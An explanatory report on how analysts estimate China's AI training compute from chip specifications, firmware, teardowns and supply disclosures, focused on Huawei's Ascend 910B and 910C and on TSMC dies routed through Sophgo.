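# Interpreting foreign chip specifications, firmware and manufacturing disclosures to assess AI compute capability

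## How evidence about a chip becomes an estimate of training capacity

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, nearly all of which run on specialised chips. A country's stock of these chips therefore limits how large a model its developers can train. No government publishes an inventory of its country's chips, and chip makers rarely disclose how many they produce, so outsiders estimate the total from specification sheets, software, dismantled chips, company statements and leaks. Most of this work concerns China, especially the Ascend chips of Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips.

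In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce estimated China's output for that year at 200,000 AI chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology works mostly from technical documents and has tracked more than 180 AI chip products from over 30 Chinese organisations. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps public databases of chips, data centres and training runs. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, takes chips apart and images the silicon. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, models the supply chain and sells its data to subscribers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, multiplies the performance in Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps by the number of chips each company might make.

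The main decision that rests on these numbers is how to set export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200, partly, as McGuire reports, out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. McGuire concluded from the evidence that it was not, and argued for keeping the controls. The resulting rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opened case-by-case review to chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. By November 2026 the bureau had licensed 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that applicants sought to sell to China, according to a congressional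 committee cited in Kommersant's *Министерство торговли США разрешило продать Китаю 879 тыс. ИИ-чипов Nvidia и AMD* (2026).

A further rule took effect that month. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres in any country if those centres give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, the legal measure of a chip's speed. That equals only about 760 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that most analysts use as their yardstick.

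### The parts of an AI chip

Epoch AI points out in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia that "chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or a package, which is the finished product that combines dies and memory. Manufacturers cannot make a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield (the share that work). Designers who want more computing power therefore put several dies in one package. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable chip in 2025, has two compute dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each.

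Confusing dies with packages can double an estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each 910C package uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million packages if none were lost in assembly.

An Ascend compute die does its arithmetic in AI cores, which are identical blocks repeated across the silicon. Each core has a matrix unit, which multiplies whole grids of numbers at once, and one or more vector units, which work on lists of numbers. Training needs both, though CSET attributes most of a core's performance to the matrix unit. A die can have more cores than the customer can use, because the maker can switch off faulty ones and sell the chip as a lower grade.

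The memory sits beside the compute dies. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on the chip, and memory bandwidth determines how fast data can reach the cores. Large training runs also depend on the network between packages, because thousands of chips share one model and must keep exchanging results. Blablová and Rahman (2025) stress in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that a slow network leaves chips waiting for data during training, however fast their cores are.

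### Peak performance

A chip's peak performance is the number of operations it would complete each second if every unit were busy in every clock cycle:

peak performance = operations per cycle per core × number of active cores × clock speed

For Huawei's Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, CSET uses 8,704 operations per cycle per core. A version with 20 active cores running at 1.8 billion cycles a second has a peak of 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 billion, or about 313 trillion operations per second (313 TFLOPS).

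That figure holds for 16-bit numbers (FP16). On most chips, halving the number of bits per value roughly doubles the peak, so a figure without its number format is close to useless. Figures can also differ by a factor of two because of how operations are counted. The basic step in AI arithmetic is a multiplication followed by an addition, which chip makers normally count as two operations and some other sources count as one. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" figures, which are twice the ordinary "dense" ones because they assume that the chip can skip half of the values. Comparing a sparse figure for one chip with a dense figure for another therefore introduces a twofold error.

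### From peak performance to training operations

The full calculation for a country's chips, or for one company's, is a product of five terms:

training operations = peak performance × units made × share installed and working × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak performance that a real training run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips lose time to memory and network delays. Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large training runs.

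When the number of chips is known, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues calculate the compute used to train a single model as training time × chips × peak speed × utilisation. Epoch AI applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by days of use) on Nvidia V100s. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second (125 TFLOPS) at 16 bits. With an assumed utilisation of 30 percent and 86,400 seconds in a day, the result is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Even with the chip type and chip-days reported, the number format and utilisation are guesses.

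A second method uses no hardware data. For a standard language model, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Epoch AI prefers this method where developers publish enough detail, because it avoids guessing the utilisation. If a developer discloses the model, data, chips and training time, the two methods can be combined to calculate the utilisation, which is the operation count divided by the most operations the chips could theoretically have performed in that time.

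### The evidence for each link

The inputs come in three grades. A figure is measured if someone other than the maker has observed it on a physical chip or a running system, stated if the maker or the developer who uses the chip has published it, and inferred if an analyst has deduced it from other information.

| Link | Evidence that informs it | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | Specification sheets, drivers and firmware, die images from teardowns | Stated, sometimes with a measured check |
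| Units made | Wafer and memory supplies, revenue, leaks; teardowns show which factory made the dies | Inferred |
| Share installed and working | Data-centre records, power capacity, trade statistics | Inferred |
| Utilisation | Published training runs, benchmarks | Stated where published, otherwise assumed |
| Running time | Published training runs | Stated where published, otherwise assumed |

BIS requires an independent US laboratory to test samples from each shipment of American chips to China and confirm their processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and chip-to-chip link speed. Foreign analysts have no such laboratory report for Huawei's Ascend chips, so their estimates start from the specifications Huawei states.

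An estimate derived from a measurement can be less certain than the measurement. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tested the 910C and put it at about 60 percent of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply that percentage to the H100's specified 989 TFLOPS to get 593 TFLOPS, about 80 percent of the 910C's theoretical maximum of 752. They infer that DeepSeek's measured ratio refers to the H100's specification, but they also cite tests in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 TFLOPS. If DeepSeek meant 60 percent of what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C managed 420 to 450 TFLOPS, which is 56 to 60 percent of its maximum.

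Evidence is thinnest on the share of chips that are installed and working. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips that makers have delivered, which may not be switched on for some time, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. A direct census of data centres would be better, but the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. When Epoch AI knows a site's power supply but not its chips, it sometimes estimates the site's performance from that power supply and the operations per watt of the most likely chip.

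A country's developers may also use chips that were not produced domestically. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Their evidence includes a trade gap: China records 75 times more server imports of Taiwanese origin, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The gap alone is weak evidence, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The high average price of the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia is stronger evidence. An H100 draws 700 watts, or nearly 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s if the figure refers to whole facilities. This conversion is rough, but it shows that an estimate of Huawei's output can miss more than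 half of the computing power in China.

### H100-equivalents and the spread of errors

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. For a chip with no native 8-bit floating-point format, such as the 910C, it divides the 16-bit peak by the H100's 989 TFLOPS. A 910C with a 16-bit peak of 800 TFLOPS therefore counts as 0.81 H100-equivalents. Unit counts overstate the relative capacity of a company that makes weaker chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million units in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent.

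The H100-equivalent covers only the first two links of the chain. It leaves out memory, networking, software and whether the chips are running.

Training capacity is estimated by multiplying several quantities, so their errors multiply too. One example is the training that the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 could do in 90 days if every installed chip were used for it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects unit counts from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis) and peak figures of 780 to 800 TFLOPS. The example also assumes a utilisation of 30 to 50 percent and, purely for illustration, an installed share of 60 to 95 percent. The low values give 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations and the high values give 1.9 × 10²⁷, nearly six times as much, although no single quantity varies by much more than a factor of two. The peak figure attracts most of the publicity but contributes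 almost nothing to the spread.

The links are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in proportional terms, the combined range shrinks from sixfold to a little under threefold. Analysts usually find such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies them and records the result, many thousands of times. You et al. use this method to estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 units would come to at most about 160,000 H100-equivalents, far below that interval. You et al. set the official figure aside as inconsistent with the others, and suggest that it may count only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Their interval therefore depends on excluding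 it. Independence is also doubtful, because a batch of unreliable chips would lower both the share in working order and, by interrupting training runs, the utilisation.

Epoch AI allows for wider errors when it grades its estimates of single training runs. An estimate has a 90 percent probability of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, in either direction, if it is graded "confident", a factor of 10 if "likely", and a factor of 31 if "speculative". An estimate that lacks only a utilisation figure is still graded "confident". The GPT-4 estimate is graded "speculative" because the model's hardware and training time are known only from second-hand reports.

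How much this spread matters depends on the question. McGuire treated 800,000 Ascends in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, and Epoch AI has since adopted the same number as its own estimate. This barely affects McGuire's conclusion, since even 800,000 chips gave Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. A factor of two matters much more for whether a Chinese developer could train a model of a given size, but a national total cannot settle that question anyway. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 Ascends they expected for 2025 could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year. However, dozens of companies would share those chips, and many would be running finished models instead of training new ones.

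### Why one number cannot rank chips for both training and inference

Running a finished model, called inference, puts different demands on a chip than training does. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips at once for weeks, so it needs high peak performance, fast memory and a fast network together. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and must reread the model's parameters from memory at each step.

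Peak performance can matter very little in decode, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. The 910C can read 3,200 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 46 times a second. Each token for a single user requires one full read, which caps that user's answer at about 46 tokens a second. Each token also takes about two operations per parameter, so the chip performs only about 6.4 TFLOPS, less than 1 percent of its peak. Serving many users together uses the cores more fully, because each read of the parameters serves every user, but memory bandwidth often remains the limit.

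Huawei's two 2026 chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, share a compute die and each count as about half an H100, but they suit different work. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has 4 and suits decode far better. The choice of measure also changes the national comparison. Counting only the Ascends that Chinese-made HBM could support in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship nearly 200 times as much arithmetic performance as Huawei but only 71 times as much memory bandwidth. ByteDance and Tencent also planned to divide work between chips, using Huawei's for inference and keeping their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

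## Huawei's Ascend 910B: recalculating a performance claim from technical documents

Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made its compute dies until 2020, when US export rules effectively barred foreign factories from manufacturing for Huawei. A second generation, the Ascend 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. The stated 16-bit peak rose from 320 TFLOPS for the fastest 910 to 400 TFLOPS for the fastest 910B, so on paper Huawei improved peak performance by 25 percent after losing TSMC as its manufacturer.

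In 2024 CSET checked this gain against the manuals for both generations and the documents for more than 20 server products that contain the chips. It recalculated each stated peak from the number of cores, the clock speed and the operations per cycle, and looked for inconsistencies. It found an error in one clock speed and a contradiction in another, and concluded that a quarter of the gain came from a change in how Huawei counts operations. Huawei did change its counting, but its own description of the hardware implies an effect only half as large.

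### Which chip a document describes

Huawei's names make it hard to tell which chip a document is about. The 910 B, a 2019 design, and the 910B, from 2022, have names that differ only by a space. The first generation came in five models: the 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. The second generation is the 910B, with grades numbered 910B1 to 910B4.

CSET cites March 2022 documents for a Chinese server, the Zhaohan RA5900-A, which uses the 910 A, 910 B or 910 B Pro. Computing centres in Changsha, Chongqing and Guizhou have installed these servers. A reader who mistook the "910 B" for the newer 910B would date the newer chip seven months too early, and would think the three centres' chips were Chinese-made when TSMC had made them.

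The name "Ascend 910" without a letter is also ambiguous. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the two-die package usually called the 910C. That package has a peak of about 752 TFLOPS, nearly three times that of the chip Huawei announced under the same name in 2019.

Even the original 910 had several ratings. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), a set of Huawei conference slides, lists it at 256 TFLOPS. Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) lists an accelerator card with the chip at 280 TFLOPS. Huawei (2021) also advertised its Atlas 800 server at 2.56 PFLOPS, or 320 TFLOPS for each of the eight 910s that TechInsights counts in that server. The 910B's 400 TFLOPS is therefore 25 percent above the fastest 910 but 56 percent above the chip as first announced. CSET reasonably compares the fastest grade of each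 generation, but this choice of baseline affects the result more than the counting change does.

### Checking the clock speeds

CSET applied the peak-performance formula to every 910B grade, using 8,704 operations per cycle per core. Huawei's documents list the 910B3 with a peak of 313 TFLOPS, 20 active cores and a clock speed of 1.65 GHz, but the formula gives only 287 TFLOPS for that core count and speed. CSET also noticed that the 910B4 had the same core count and clock speed but a stated peak of 280 TFLOPS. When CSET recalculated the 910B3's peak using 1.8 GHz, the documented speed of the 910B2, the result was 313.3 TFLOPS. It concluded that the 1.65 GHz listed for the 910B3 was an error.

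The mismatch shows that one of the numbers is wrong, but not which one. The core count cannot be the only mistake, because 313 TFLOPS at 1.65 GHz would require 21.8 cores, which is not a whole number, but the stated peak could be. A later source supports CSET's choice. *AscendFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) presents encryption software for the 910B3 and derives a peak of 295 TFLOPS for the chip's matrix units from CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips. Each core's matrix unit performs 8,192 operations per cycle, and 8,192 × 20 × 1.8 GHz is 294.9 TFLOPS. At 1.65 GHz the result would be 270. The 295 figure was calculated rather than measured, and like the 313 it relies on information from Huawei, but the two figures count different units and both point to a clock speed of 1.8 GHz.

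The documents are less consistent about the 910B4's clock speed. Some give 1.5 GHz and others 1.65 GHz, which correspond to 261 and 287 TFLOPS under the formula. CSET preferred 1.65 GHz because 287 is closer to the stated 280. Neither speed fits exactly, since 280 TFLOPS would require about 1.61 GHz. The 910B4's peak is therefore uncertain by a few percent.

| Grade | Active cores | Clock speed | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | Memory and bandwidth |
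|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1 | 25, later 24 | About 1.84 GHz, inferred from the stated peak | 400 stated, for 25 cores | 64 GB, 1,600 GB/s |
| 910B2 | 24 | 1.8 GHz | 376 calculated | 64 GB, 1,600 GB/s |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 GHz, corrected from 1.65 | 313 stated and calculated | 64 GB, 1,600 GB/s |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 GHz, or 1.5 in some documents | 280 stated, 287 calculated | 32 GB, 800 GB/s |

*ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing AI models for Ascend chips, separately supports the 910B2's core count, listing 24 matrix units and 48 vector units.

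The last column matters as much as the peak. The 910B4 has about 90 percent of the 910B3's stated peak but half its memory capacity and bandwidth, because it carries two stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of four. It would generate text roughly half as fast when memory bandwidth is the limit. An estimate that counts 910Bs without separating them by grade misses this difference.

### Counting the vector units

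The 8,704 operations per core per cycle come from two kinds of unit. TechInsights reports that each core of the original 910 has 4,096 units that each perform one 16-bit multiply-add per cycle. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so these units contribute 8,192. The vector units contribute the other 512. In the 2019 slides, a vector unit handles 2,048 bits at once, or 128 values of 16 bits, so a multiply-add on each value makes 256 operations per cycle. The 910B has two vector units per core, up from one in the 910, which brings the total to 512.

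The 910B3 has a peak of 4.61 trillion 32-bit integer additions per second, according to You and colleagues. A 2,048-bit vector unit holds 64 values of 32 bits, so 40 such units running at 1.8 GHz would perform 4.61 trillion additions per second. The 910B3 therefore appears to have two vector units for each of its 20 cores, each as wide as the one in the 910.

Huawei's peak figure for the 910 excludes the vector units. With 32 cores at 1.0 GHz, the matrix units alone reach 262 TFLOPS, but Huawei rounded the per-core figure to 8 TFLOPS, which gives a total of 256. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic for the 910, also attributes all 256 TFLOPS to the matrix units. The 910B3's stated 313 TFLOPS, however, matches 20 cores at 1.8 GHz only with the vector units included.

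CSET suggests that Huawei left them out of the first figure because programmers could not use them for machine learning on the older chip. The 2019 slides make this explanation doubtful because they show vector instructions in the sequence a programmer writes, and use the language model BERT as an example of balancing matrix and vector work.

Huawei's engineers have continued to calculate the maximum both with and without vector units. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 614 TFLOPS on the two-die package for an optimised attention calculation, one of the main steps in a language model, and describes this as 86.8 percent of the maximum. That implies a maximum of 707 TFLOPS, the figure for 48 cores at 1.8 GHz with matrix units alone. Zuo and colleagues report 6,688 tokens per second and 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS for the same package. Dividing the first number by the second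 gives 1,503 TFLOPS at 8 bits, or about 752 at 16 bits, the figure for 48 cores with vector units included. The 614 TFLOPS in *AMLA* would be 82 percent of that maximum.

The matrix-only figure is better for comparisons with Nvidia because the H100's 989 TFLOPS covers only its matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Vector units also can do little of the matrix multiplication that dominates training, so including their operations makes the 910B look about 6 percent faster at that work than it is.

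### Testing CSET's division of the gain

CSET attributes 40 of the 80 TFLOPS separating the fastest 910 from the fastest 910B to a higher clock speed, 20 to the second vector unit in each core, and 20 to Huawei's inclusion of vector units in the 910B's total. It calculates that the 910 would have reached 340 TFLOPS if its vector units had also been counted, which leaves a real gain of 60 TFLOPS.

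This division does not follow from CSET's own formula, in which vector units supply 512 of the 8,704 operations, or just under 6 percent. That is about 24 of the 910B's 400 TFLOPS. CSET assigns 40 TFLOPS to the second vector unit and the change in counting together, which is more than all the chip's vector units can perform.

The error probably lies in the 340. Counting the 910's single vector unit raises the operations per core from 8,192 to 8,448, or 3.1 percent, and the peak from 320 to 330 TFLOPS. A peak of 340 results only if the older core also gets 8,704 operations, which means giving it a second vector unit that it did not have. The corrected steps are:

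| Change | Resulting peak (TFLOPS) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest 910 as Huawei stated it | 320 | |
| Count its one vector unit per core | 330 | +10 |
| Add a second vector unit per core | 340 | +10 |
| Raise the clock speed and reduce the cores to 25 | 400 | +60 |

The change in counting therefore explains an eighth of the advertised gain, and the hardware improved by 70 TFLOPS.

The last row combines two large, opposing effects. To reach 320 TFLOPS, the 910 must run at 1.22 GHz with 32 active cores, or at 1.30 GHz with 30. The 910B1 runs at about 1.84 GHz, which is 41 to 51 percent faster. With the old number of cores, the higher clock speed would have produced 480 to 512 TFLOPS, but the loss of five to seven cores reduced this to 400. CSET attributes 40 TFLOPS to clock speed, which understates how much Huawei depended on it, because CSET's breakdown has no entry for the missing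 cores.

CSET's finding that the 910B has about 1.2 times the performance of the 910 still holds after these corrections. The ratio is 1.18 with matrix units alone and 1.21 with every vector unit on both chips included. CSET also believes that Huawei cut the 910B1 grade from 25 active cores to 24, but it found no stated peak for the newer version. If the clock speed stayed the same, the peak fell from 400 to 384 TFLOPS, a larger difference than the counting change makes. Using 400 for every 910B1 would then overstate the newer version's peak.

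### The 910C entry that fell from 50 cores to 24

CSET found a larger revision in the documents for the next chip, the 910C. Early versions listed 50 cores for its fastest grade, and later versions listed 24, the same number as the revised 910B1. CSET inferred that Huawei had planned to double the 910B's performance but then reduced the specification, possibly because of manufacturing problems.

The 910C that Huawei later sold does join two dies, as *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes. Zuo and colleagues count 24 matrix units and 48 vector units on each die, so the package has 48 cores. A simpler reading of the revision is that the first entry described the package and the second described one die. The package would then have gone from 50 cores to 48, losing one per die, as in the 910B1.

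This is plausible given how Huawei's software treats the chip. Zuo and colleagues assign separate parts of a model to individual dies. Huawei's manual for its model compiler refers programmers to configuration files that list the cores of each "AI processor", and its example shows 24 matrix and 48 vector units. A programmer who works with one die at a time needs the core count for that die. The documents do not rule out CSET's reading, though, since Huawei could have shelved the two-die design and later returned to it.

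An analyst who took the listed 24 cores as the total for the whole package would calculate a peak of 376 TFLOPS at 1.8 GHz, half the correct 752. The 800 TFLOPS often given for the 910C is twice the 910B1's 400, and so corresponds to the original 50 cores.

### Why the 910B has fewer cores

The first-generation models have 30 to 32 active cores, while the 910B grades have 20 to 25. The documents show only active cores, and CSET offered two explanations for the drop.

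In one, both generations have 32 cores on the die, but SMIC's manufacturing is so prone to defects that Huawei can switch on only 20 to 25 of them. Poor yield would then be the main constraint. As SMIC reduced defects, Huawei could sell faster chips from the same number of wafers.

In the other, Huawei designed a smaller die with fewer cores to fit more dies on each of SMIC's scarce wafers. Capacity would then be the constraint. Better yield would still produce more working chips, but it could not add cores that the die lacks, and a large increase in output would require more wafers. CSET estimated the benefit by removing six cores of 5.7 square millimetres each from the 910, which shrinks the die from 456 to 422 square millimetres and raises the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131, or 9 percent. CSET cautioned that the real 910B also had a much larger shared cache (fast memory on the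 die), up from 32 to 192 megabytes.

Photographs of the silicon contradict both explanations as CSET stated them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports on images posted by someone using the name Kurnalsalts. The original 910 die has 32 cores on 456 square millimetres, while the 910B die appears to have 25 cores on 666 square millimetres. So Huawei did not switch off seven or more cores of a 32-core design, and it did not make the die smaller. The count of 25 comes from one person's reading of an image, but it matches the highest core count in Huawei's documents.

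Because the 910B die is larger than the older one, Huawei gets roughly 35 percent fewer dies from each wafer, before any losses to defects. A standard geometric approximation, with the same margins that CSET assumed, gives about 76 dies per wafer for the 910B and 117 for the older die, the latter close to CSET's figure of 120.

Most of the extra area lies outside the parts that CSET's performance formula covers. A 910 with 25 of its original cores would measure about 416 square millimetres, leaving 250 unexplained. The 2019 slides give a vector unit an area of 0.9 square millimetres, so 25 more would add only 22 or 23. The rest must come from the sixfold larger cache, a manufacturing process that packs transistors less densely, or other design changes. Tom's Hardware considers lower density more likely than a costly redesign of the cores, but does not discuss the cache. The photographs are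 not enough to separate these causes, and the two sources disagree on the process, which is SMIC's N+1 according to Tom's Hardware and N+2 according to CSET.

The capacity explanation may still hold in a weaker form, in which Huawei dropped seven cores to limit the growth of a die that was getting larger for other reasons. Keeping them would have added at least 40 square millimetres if the new cores are no smaller than the old ones. A wafer would then hold about 71 dies instead of 76, so the saving is modest.

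Yield still helps to explain the differences among the 910B grades. The original 910B1 needed all 25 cores on the die to work, so one faulty core was enough to disqualify a die. If, for illustration, each core had an independent 4 percent chance of a defect, only 36 percent of dies would have all 25 cores working, while 74 percent would have at least 24. Allowing one faulty core would double the supply of the top grade, which may be why Huawei revised the specification. Nearly all dies would qualify for the 20-core grades.

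The grades do not establish the defect rate, however, because Huawei can also sell a fully working die as a 20-core chip. The documents also do not show how many chips of each grade it ships. Nor is it safe to assume that SMIC made a given 910B die. According to SemiAnalysis, the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC could go into the 910B as well as the 910C. Even a complete record of sales by grade would therefore mix the yields of two manufacturers.

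## The Ascend 910C teardowns: who made the chip

A specification sheet lists a chip's cores, clock speed and memory, but not the factory that made it. TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its compute die. Until that finding in October 2024, press reports said SMIC had made the chip, because TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Each 910B therefore seemed to show what China's own factories could do. In 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

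### How a teardown identifies the manufacturer

TechInsights sells its Ascend analyses to subscribers, but its rival SemiAnalysis has published much of a similar analysis. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the first public teardown from a laboratory that SemiAnalysis has built in Oregon. The chip examined is the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, but the steps are much the same for an AI chip.

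Engineers first open the package by removing the lid and dissolving or cutting away the material around the dies. They sometimes X-ray the package beforehand to see how the parts are stacked. An AI chip's package holds several dies, which can come from different factories, so engineers have to identify each one separately.

Next they read the markings. A processor die usually carries its designer's name or a design code, neither of which reveals the factory. Markings on memory are more useful, because the large memory companies manufacture what they design. Ahmad and Wagner traced one phone's memory to Samsung by identifying the dies as a particular Samsung part. The marking on another memory package named the Chinese maker CXMT, which had assembled it in week 45 of 2025.

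The engineers then measure and photograph the die. The 910B's compute die is 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 665.6 square millimetres. A die's size and core layout identify its design, so engineers can tell whether two products use the same die.

To find the factory, they cut thin slices through the die and image them with an electron microscope. The slices show the transistors from the side, including the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) and the gates that switch them on and off. Two useful dimensions are the gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, and the cell height, which is the height of the standard rows in which designers arrange transistors. Engineers compare these dimensions with those of a chip whose manufacturer they already know. Ahmad and Wagner used a MediaTek phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process, a later version of TSMC's 7-nanometre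 technology. Their figures show how close the candidates are:

| Process | Gate pitch (nanometres) | Cell height (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 |
| SMIC N+2 | About 63 | 252 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 |

Cell height distinguishes TSMC's N6 from SMIC's N+3, while gate pitch alone would not. But cell height can still mislead, because TSMC also offers larger cells with three fins per transistor instead of two. Laboratories therefore compare several features, including fin shape and the position of the electrical contacts. Ahmad and Wagner caution that their finest measurements come from a few cuts and are approximate.

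### The findings and the companies' replies

The first result became public through anonymous sources familiar with an unpublished report. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), they said TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, reported that TSMC had used its 7-nanometre process.

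TechInsights told TSMC before releasing the report, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, as Freifeld reported for Reuters in October 2024. TSMC said it complied with export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* raised an innocent explanation, that TSMC might have made and shipped the chips before it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses, which were again available only to subscribers. That October it issued a statement on the results, which Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported. TechInsights found foreign parts in multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the compute dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, made by Samsung in one sample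 and SK Hynix in another.

The full article, which a forum user reposted under the title *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, includes the manufacturers' replies. TSMC said the 910C appeared to contain the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. It said "shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then", and that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020. Samsung said it followed US export rules and had no business relationship with the companies those rules cover. Huawei did not respond.

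None of the three suppliers denied making the parts. TSMC's reply is stronger evidence than the press accounts of the teardown, because TSMC can check the die against its own production records and had good reason to dispute the finding if it was wrong. The reply also rules out the innocent explanation for the compute dies, that they were made before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei directly in 2020. If TSMC halted manufacturing in October 2024, it had been making the chip until about then.

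The memory makers' replies are less conclusive. Both companies introduced HBM2E years ago, and the United States did not restrict sales of such memory to China as a whole until December 2024. Huawei could have bought it through an intermediary before then, when the sale to the intermediary was still legal, or obtained it later. The teardown identifies who made the memory but not how Huawei got it.

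### Sophgo and the stockpile of dies

The compute dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them from TSMC without disclosing that it would pass them on. Sophgo's order matched the chip that TechInsights had found, according to Reuters' sources cited in TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which the US government later sanctioned.

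Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They wrote in April 2025 that the United States was fining TSMC $1 billion, but six months later Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* still described the fine as a possibility.

There are two estimates of the number of dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis gives more than 2.9 million. Both could be correct, since "more than 2 million" is a minimum, but they allow very different numbers of finished chips.

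Some 910Cs fail when Huawei's suppliers join the two compute dies and the memory in one package. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 percent survived this step in early 2025. By CSIS's account, the other 25 percent were lost, along with the two dies in each. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) rewords this as 75 percent having "completed" packaging, which makes it sound as if the rest were still waiting for assembly and could become working chips later.

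| | CSIS | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| 910C packages if none fail | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| 910C packages at 75 percent packaging yield | 750,000 | 1.09 million |
| The same, if 800,000 dies went into 910Bs | 450,000 | 790,000 |

The last row matters because the 910B also uses this die, but only one per chip. Patel and colleagues divide the 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which leaves none to cover packaging losses. Applying CSIS's packaging yield reduces the number of 910Cs to about 790,000.

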